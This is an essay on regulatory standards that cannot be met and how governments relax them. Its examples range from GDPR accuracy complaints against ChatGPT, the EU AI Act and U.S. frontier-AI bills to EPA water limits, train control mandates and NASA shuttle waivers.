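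A second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. That case also went to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing it. Newman's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (2025) reported that the head of Poland's authority expected in May 2025 to decide a separate ChatGPT case within weeks. Ten months later, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that no authority except the Garante had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

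This resembles the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's long reluctance to list carcinogens when listing seemed to require zero emissions. But the rest of the Italian case points to a different cause, the transfer to Ireland, which delayed enforcement of the achievable requirements as well as the impossible one. OpenAI could easily have reported the data leak to the Garante or published a clearer privacy notice, and the charges over those failures have also ended without a penalty.

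Ireland's Data Protection Commission has moved faster when companies could comply by not doing something. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. The commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, announced that several companies had given up plans to train models on people's private messages. Its September report on five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), groups its observations under six headings, none of which is accuracy. A regulator that relies on negotiation needs to make definite requests, and "do not train on private messages" is much more definite than "be accurate".

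There is some reason to suspect selective enforcement. Every chatbot invents facts, but the Garante's charge and both noyb complaints were against OpenAI. In its defence, the company cited a 2023 study in which its models hallucinated less than those of the other leading services. If the study was right, OpenAI was the closest of them to complying. However, ChatGPT was by far the best-known chatbot, and the Garante opened its investigation after a bug showed users the titles of other people's conversations. Neither fact suggests that officials chose OpenAI for an improper reason.

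The rule's effect on ChatGPT is hard to isolate. The Garante's temporary ban led OpenAI, within weeks, to publish a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduce an age check, but these changes did not make the answers more accurate. The false story about Holmen stopped appearing after ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people, according to an account reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI had a commercial reason to add web search anyway. It told the Garante that it worked on accuracy because better answers made the product more useful.

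German courts have approached false answers differently. A Munich court ruled against Google in June 2026 because its AI-generated search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). By October, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026). A judge in such a case has to decide whether a particular statement was false and who is responsible for it. The judge does not have to decide how accurate a language model must be in general, a question the data protection authorities have left open.

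### Training data "free of errors"

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending, policing and medical devices, to be trained, validated and tested on data that was "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A company that broke this rule could be fined up to €30 million or 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. This was the draft's heaviest penalty, and the only other offence that carried it was using AI in a prohibited way.

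Technology companies and trade associations rightly objected that no large dataset is free of errors. The computer scientists Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. One of these, a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition systems, had almost 3,000 wrong labels. More checking would have caught more mistakes, but checkers make mistakes too, and some photographs have no single correct label.

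Meeting the requirement would also have improved safety less than its strictness suggested. For example, one system for detecting skin cancer might learn from 100,000 photographs of people of every skin colour, 1 percent of them randomly mislabelled, while another learns from perfectly labelled photographs of pale skin only. The first may work well for everyone, while the second is likely to miss cancers on dark skin. The second system's data would have failed the requirement to be "representative" and "complete", but the first system would also have broken the rule because its data were not "free of errors".

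The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. Lawmakers also halved the maximum fine for breaking the rule, to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. One of the draft's explanatory recitals had already mentioned the system's purpose, so defenders could say the draft was never meant to require perfection, but a company facing a fine of 6 percent of its turnover would have been unwise to rely on a recital.

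This relaxation probably gave up less than the others. The original wording would have put every company in breach, so an inspector who found a mislabelled photograph would have learned nothing about how careful the company was. The softer wording lets her ask why the company did not run a standard check for mislabelled data. But the company knows its data better than she does and can exaggerate how hard the check would have been. Nobody yet knows whether the new wording will lead to cleaner data, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

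### Waiting for technical standards

The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Act describes them in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but they were late. The law firm Cooley notes that companies were unsure how to show they complied without them.

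This was a practical difficulty more than an impossibility. A company could keep records, test its system and clean its data without an official standard. But it could not be sure that a regulator would accept the result, and it might have to redo expensive work once the standard appeared. Waiting for the standard could solve this problem, whereas no delay would enable a company to meet a rule demanding perfect data.

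In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that tied the start of the duties to the missing documents. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or twelve months after for AI built into regulated products. Even if the documents never became available, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

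Parliament and the member states kept those final dates but removed the link to the standards. According to the National Law Review, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It gave stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, sixteen more months, and moved the deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

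The missing standards were a real reason for the delay, but not the only one. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also gives this reason, saying that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause, partly because of concerns about competitiveness. Under the adopted text, the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier or are still unfinished. If lawmakers had wanted only to wait for the standards, they could have made the duties start soon after the standards were published.

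Fixed dates have advantages. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that the proposal would have left businesses unsure of their deadline, because the Commission could have made the rules apply sooner than they expected. Company experts also do much of the drafting of standards. With the trigger in place, slow drafting would have postponed their employers' obligations, until the final date at the latest. With a fixed date, it only leaves companies less time to use the standard.

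Lawmakers did not formally adopt the delay until June 2026, and by then a company preparing for the August deadline had probably paid for much of the work. The delay excused its less prepared competitors, a result that the American judges who reviewed the 1975 car exhaust limits had worried about. The requirements remain largely intact, so the delay may still lead to compliance. But if companies now expect another postponement in 2027, the extra time will have achieved little.

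### California's bill and its successors

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. Its central duty changed several times, and later laws in California and New York changed it again.

| Version | Main safety duty of the developer |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | Reasonably exclude the possibility that the model has a hazardous capability, or else train it under strict safeguards |
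| SB 1047, summer 2024 | Have a safety plan that gives reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Take reasonable care to avoid that risk, and do not release a model that poses it |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Follow a written safety protocol, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
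| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models |

Critics of SB 1047 said that a developer cannot know what other people will do with a general-purpose model, especially one they can download and modify. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the bill to holding an electric motor manufacturer liable because somebody put its motor in a bomb.

The first three versions in the table differ in how far they depend on things a developer cannot control. Excluding a hazardous capability requires knowing what the model can do, which testers may not know. Giving assurance requires some confidence about the outcome, while taking care concerns only the developer's own conduct. A driver can always drive carefully, but she cannot assure anyone that a child will not run into the road. Wiener fixed a real problem when he replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care"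 in August 2024, since Anthropic had written a year earlier that nobody could generally provide affirmative evidence of a model's safety.

Calling the early versions impossible to meet was an exaggeration. They required reasonable confidence, not proof. A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities could still train its model under safeguards, such as a means of shutting it down. The requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury alarmed people more than it should have, because an honest mistake is not perjury. Wiener also removed that penalty and largely limited the state's power to seek fines to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent.

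Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used in a risky setting might be just as dangerous. Softening the duty of care had won over one important critic and perhaps some legislators, but it did not address Newsom's objection.

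A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) treats as a later version of the vetoed bill. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it contains no general duty to keep the risk reasonable. Newsom may have signed it because that duty was dropped. His own thinking may also have changed, since he had spent the year taking advice from a group of experts who recommended more transparency.

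### The ban that New York removed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It forbade large developers to release a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum classed this ban as strict liability, since a developer could break it even after testing the model carefully.

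A developer could have obeyed the ban, because an "unreasonable" risk is more than a small one and a developer in doubt could have held the model back. The difficulty was that a developer with a model in Karnofsky's grey zone might have learned only in court whether its risk was unreasonable. But the state's attorney general would have had to prove that it was, and the same uncertainty would have made that difficult too.

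Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. Orrick (2026) noted that the signed text still contained the ban, but an amendment removed it in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment also deleted a requirement to hire an outside auditor every year. Any large developer can hire an auditor, so that requirement was not deleted because it was impossible to meet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* gives a likelier explanation for both deletions. Differences between the two states' bills had raised concerns that companies would face a patchwork of rules, and the governor's amendments brought New York's law close to California's.

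The lawyer Michael Atleson, quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called the duties in the signed version of the RAISE Act "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amended law requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. If the developer finds them inadequate, it can still release the model unless its own framework forbids it, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework permissive.

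The ban was removed before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it never applied to any model, and nobody will find out whether developers would have met it, stopped releasing models or disputed the meaning of "unreasonable". The attorney general will be able to sue a developer for failing to publish what the law requires, but not simply for releasing a model that was too dangerous.

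## Ways to keep the goal while enforcing something achievable

When New York deleted its ban on dangerous releases, it gave up both the power to enforce the ban and the written judgement that nobody should make such a release. A legislature can instead keep that judgement as a goal while enforcing something easier, or keep the standard binding but allow more time or temporary exceptions. Governments and agencies have tried all of these, mostly outside AI, with very uneven results.

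### Two numbers for the same water

For most drinking water contaminants, including benzene, EPA publishes an enforceable limit beside its health goal. EPA sets the goal without regard to cost or equipment, and acknowledges that it sometimes chooses "levels which water systems cannot meet". The limit must be as close to the goal as is feasible, which means a level that the best available technology can achieve in the field as well as in the laboratory, taking cost into account. If the benefits of that limit would not justify its cost, EPA may set a looser one. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants* (2022) explains that EPA must include the goal in its proposal for the limit, so it can't propose a limit without showing what health alone would require.

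A recent example is perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), one of the PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s to make products resist water and stains. PFOA breaks down very slowly and builds up in the body, and studies link it to cancer and to harm to unborn babies. In April 2024 EPA set a goal of zero for PFOA and a limit of 4 parts per trillion. That was about the lowest concentration that EPA thought laboratories could measure reliably, so inspectors could hardly have enforced a stricter limit. A water system at exactly 4 parts per trillion complies, but its annual report to customers must still print the goal of zero beside the limit, which shows them that water meeting the legal limit may still be harmful.

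The gap between the goal and the enforceable limit has narrowed for some contaminants but not for others. All four contaminants in the table have a goal of zero.

| Contaminant | Earlier enforced level | Latest enforced level |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene | None | 5 parts per billion, adopted in 1987 |
| Arsenic | 50 parts per billion | 10 parts per billion, adopted in 2001 |
| Lead | 15 parts per billion | 10 parts per billion, adopted in 2024 |
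| PFOA | None | 0.004 parts per billion, adopted in 2024 |

Publishing a goal shows how far the enforceable limit falls short of it, but closing that gap seems to take something more, such as a deadline from Congress. EPA must review each limit every six years to see whether new evidence or technology calls for a change, but a goal of zero does not require it to make one. The benzene limit has not changed in nearly forty years. The arsenic limit fell after Congress ordered the agency in 1996 to write a new one by a set date.

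Lead needs a different kind of rule because much of it comes from the pipe between the water main and the house, so a utility cannot guarantee the level at every tap. Instead, the utility has to act if more than a tenth of the homes it samples exceed a set level. The 2024 rule, which CDM Smith's *Challenges to the LCRI* calls the most significant change to federal lead standards in more than 30 years, also requires utilities to replace nearly all lead pipes of this kind by 2037. Utilities can do this work, and each pipe they remove brings a household closer to the goal of lead-free water.

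Even this rule faces a legal challenge from water utilities, which a federal court was due to hear on 30 September, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026). NRDC, an environmental group, is among those defending the rule in court, and EPA has defended it too. But E&E News' *EPA guidance on lead pipes could delay replacements* reported that the agency had also issued guidance on "flexibilities" that critics think could keep lead pipes in use for longer.

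### Extra time for PFOA

U.S. water law requires any revision of a standard to maintain or increase the protection of health. In May 2026 EPA proposed two changes that will test this requirement. According to Harvard EELP's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the agency wants to give water systems until 2031, instead of 2029, to meet the limits for PFOA and a similar chemical, PFOS, and to rescind the limits it set in 2024 for four other PFAS.

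EPA argues that it broke the law's rules on public comment when it adopted the four limits, not that the limits are impossible to meet. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water* quotes EPA head Lee Zeldin as saying that the four chemicals "might warrant strict standards". The D.C. Circuit refused in January to strike the limits down without a full hearing. In *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings Set to Shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects opponents to sue under the rule against weakening protection if EPA goes ahead. That rule may give an agency that can't loosen a limit a reason to look for a defect in how it adopted the limit. EPA escaped its duty on greenhouse gases in a similar way, by withdrawing the finding behind it.

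Pillsbury's *From CERCLA to Drinking Water* (2026) noted in September that all the 2024 limits were still in force. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026), updated in October, still describes the extra time to comply as a proposal.

The extra time would take the form of an exemption. EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) sets out the legal tests. A water system must be unable to comply for compelling reasons, which can include cost, and unable to develop another source of water. It must also be unable to achieve compliance through reasonable management changes, and the exemption must not create an "unreasonable risk to health". The exemption can last at most three years.

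About 66,000 water systems must meet the PFOA and PFOS limits, and EPA expects so many requests that it proposes to settle most of these questions once for the whole country. On the question of inability, a system would submit a statement that it cannot comply. Some systems probably can't. EPA reports that the price of construction materials for water equipment rose more than 20 percent between 2024 and 2025, and that too few operators have the skills to run the new filters.

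But EPA also says that suitable filters are widely available and that many systems can meet the limits. It adds that some systems just above a limit might get below it quickly by using more of the carbon powder they already add to improve taste. Several of its arguments for delay are about convenience. With two more years, systems could compare sources of funding, wait for cheaper technology, and see whether planned limits on factory waste clean up their rivers. A system that could comply by 2029 at some expense would have little reason not to sign the statement.

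EPA would keep the goal at zero and the limit at 4 parts per trillion, but it proposes a threshold of 12 for deciding which risks are unreasonable. Until 2031, that threshold would matter most to many systems. If a system's water contains less than 12 parts per trillion of each chemical, the agency would accept two more years of exposure. A system at 12 or above would have to take interim measures, such as providing filter jugs or another source of water, though EPA concedes that these may not bring the water below 12.

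### Trains that brake themselves

In September 2008 a commuter train driver who had been texting ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain highly poisonous chemicals. The system uses satellite positioning, radio and trackside equipment to calculate whether a train can still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the driver does not.

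No supplier sold a system that would work across the country, where one company's trains often run on another's track. The railroads had to develop one, obtain radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission held up many of the antennas while it decided how to protect Native American historic sites. The Federal Railroad Administration had already warned Congress in 2012 that most railroads would miss the deadline, but Congress did not act until the autumn of 2015. By then several large railroads had threatened to stop carrying passengers and the poisonous chemicals rather than break the law. The threat worked, and two months before the deadline Congress postponed it to the end of 2018.

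Congress kept the same standard for the system but changed what the railroads had to do along the way. Each had to file a plan with yearly targets and report its progress every quarter, and the Railroad Administration could fine those that fell behind. A railroad could get up to two more years, but only if by the end of 2018 it had installed all its hardware, secured its radio frequencies, trained the necessary staff and started using the system on part of its network. Most railroads needed the extra time. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Railroad Administration announced that positive train control was working on all 57,536 miles of route that required it.

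The delay led to the deaths of three passengers in December 2017, when an Amtrak train took a 30-mile-per-hour curve near DuPont, Washington, at almost 80. Investigators found that positive train control would have prevented the crash. Under the original deadline, passenger trains on that line should already have had it.

Still, the impossible deadline achieved more than advice had. Federal accident investigators had been recommending automatic train control since about 1970, but few railroads had installed it by 2008. Within twelve years of the law, all of them had it on the lines Congress chose. The conditions Congress attached in 2015 probably helped, but by then the railroads had spent billions of dollars and solved many of the technical problems, so they might have finished by 2020 anyway. Moving the date worked better here than it has for city air, probably because a railroad can finish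 installing equipment, while EPA keeps tightening the ozone limit.

### Waivers that became routine

NASA gradually came to accept damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, without ever announcing that it would. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the booster's segments against the burning gas inside. Under the original design, the gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned part of one. Engineers worked out how much damage a ring could take and still seal the joint, found that this ring had been well within the margin, and let the shuttle fly again. As later flights brought worse damage, the engineers and managers widened the range they considered normal.

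In 1985 an O-ring in a space shuttle booster failed to seal, and hot gas reached the backup ring. The booster programme then placed a formal constraint on launches, meaning the shuttle should not fly until somebody had dealt with the problem. The manager in charge waived the constraint for every flight that followed. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a booster joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing the seven people on board.

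The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to how NASA had used its measurements. On one earlier flight, gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and officials had described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam meant to carry a load without cracking. If the beam cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed, even if the bridge still stands.

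The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the "normalization of deviance". People get so used to departures from their original expectations that they no longer see them as warnings. Vaughan first suspected that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule, but she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. Waivers went through official paperwork and review, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. For anyone designing exceptions, this is more troubling than rule-breaking, because it means a standard can disappear without anybody cheating.

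NASA solved the seal problem by redesigning the joint during a 32-month halt in flights, and no booster joint caused another accident. The fuel tank's foam was harder to fix. NASA specified that the tank must not shed debris that could damage the shuttle, yet foam came off on more than 80 percent of the launches for which investigators later found usable pictures. Managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of it broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the crew of seven died on the way back to Earth. When flights resumed in 2005, the redesigned tank still shed foam. For two decades NASA had kept a standard that was impossible, or nearly impossible, to meet, and had flown the shuttle in breach of it.

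Exceptions might do less damage if the people at risk had a say in them. In *What Comes after Technology*, Mank (1994) proposed letting plants apply for exceptions to the limits on toxic air pollutants that Congress had ordered in 1990. A plant would have to study its site and show that the cost of the limit was out of proportion to the benefit, and that people living nearby faced no unacceptable risk. Citizens could use the same procedure to demand a stricter limit for the plant. Mank noted that scholars disagreed about whether exceptions make rules more efficient or just encourage political manipulation, and he wanted the public to participate to protect against biased decisions.

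NASA's waivers had no such protection. The astronauts took no part in them, and the senior officials who approved Challenger's last launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings.

### Declaring that the work is unsafe

An AI developer that goes ahead without adequate safeguards could at least say so. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) suggested an escape clause for a developer that believed its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and had tried every other way of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. In some circumstances, the developer might continue to build stronger models while working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was "no longer safe". It would also have to make clear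 that the danger was immediate, not hypothetical, and be accountable for its decision to proceed.

Unlike the NASA managers, whose waivers recorded that they considered the next flight acceptable, METR's developer would record that its work was not acceptable and that it was continuing anyway. The clause should also discourage bluffing, because a company that says its rivals leave it no choice would have to call its own work dangerous, which its customers and lawyers would strongly dislike.

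Karnofsky now thinks such a declaration might not alarm anyone. Because the evidence can be ambiguous, a developer could believe its models were dangerous long before it could convince anyone else. He fears other developers would then learn that they can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

He may well be right about the public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies went on building stronger models. A declaration about a single model would be more specific, but a developer might have to repeat it for every new model, and by the fifth or sixth it could be as routine as NASA's space shuttle waivers.

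Having to report violations can change an organisation's behaviour if it dislikes reporting them. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts before and after the government began to require annual reports to customers in the late 1990s. They found that the requirement led larger systems, which had to mail the report to every customer, to cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent. Probably few customers studied the reports, but managers knew that any violation would appear in them.

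Water systems have less control over these reports than a developer would have over METR's declaration. The law sets when a system must report and what it must include, and also requires the system to notify customers within 30 days of learning that it has broken a limit. Under METR's clause, the developer itself would decide whether its work had become unsafe, and the authorities it told would gain no new power to stop the work. A law could instead require the declaration whenever an outside evaluator found the safeguards inadequate. It could also let a regulator then set conditions for continuing, so that the declaration would have a consequence even if the public took no notice.

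### Honest relaxation and quiet surrender

Five features seem to distinguish honestly relaxing a standard from quietly giving up on its goal. The original goal stays published, someone measures the shortfall, an outsider decides on the exception, the exception expires, and it is granted because the standard can't be met rather than because meeting it is inconvenient.

| | PFOA extension, as proposed | Train control after 2015 | Shuttle waivers | METR's clause |
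|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stays published | Yes | Yes | Only in technical documents | Yes |
| Shortfall is measured | Yes, by testing water | Yes, in quarterly reports | Yes, but officials took comfort from it | Partly, by testing models |
| Outsider decides | Yes, but largely on the system's word | Yes | No | No |
| Exception expires | In 2031, though states could grant more time | At the end of 2020 | After each flight, followed by another | No fixed date |
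| Reason is inability | Required by law, but weakly tested | Partly tested, by work already done | Not required | Developer must have tried everything else |

Publishing a goal does not protect anyone by itself. NASA's ban on debris stayed in the specifications while foam fell on most flights. The goal matters because shortfalls have to be measured against it. With the O-rings, for example, NASA's engineers measured the damage carefully, but they judged each burned ring by the damage that earlier rings had survived. Under the original requirement of no damage, every one of those flights had failed.

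The argument for having an outsider decide is partly an inference. It rests on comparing the Railroad Administration, which held the railroads to a final date, with NASA's managers, who did not hold themselves to theirs, and the two cases differ in many other ways. An outsider can also be too trusting, as EPA would be if it accepted every water system's statement. The split in Anthropic's version 3.0 resembles water law's two numbers, but no regulator sets or enforces the company's own part.

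Putting an expiry date on an exception does little good if renewal is automatic. A shuttle waiver covered only one flight, but the manager simply issued another for the next. The railroads, by contrast, had to show more progress to get their last two years of extra time than to get the first three. It seems sensible to make each further exception harder to get than the last, though one success is weak evidence for a general rule.

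Inability is the hardest of the five to check, because applicants gain by exaggerating their costs. Congress partly solved this by asking what each railroad had already done. A railroad that had not bought the hardware could not credibly blame its delay on a shortage of radio frequencies. Similarly, EPA could ask a water system whether it had tested filters, hired an engineer and applied for a loan. An AI developer could show how much it had spent on the missing safeguard and let outsiders inspect its failed attempts.

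A developer that wants an exception for an unreleased model should also have to explain who would be harmed if it waited until the safeguard was ready. If the railroads had carried out their 2015 threat to suspend service, they would have stranded commuters who had no other way to get to work, but nobody relies on an unreleased model yet.
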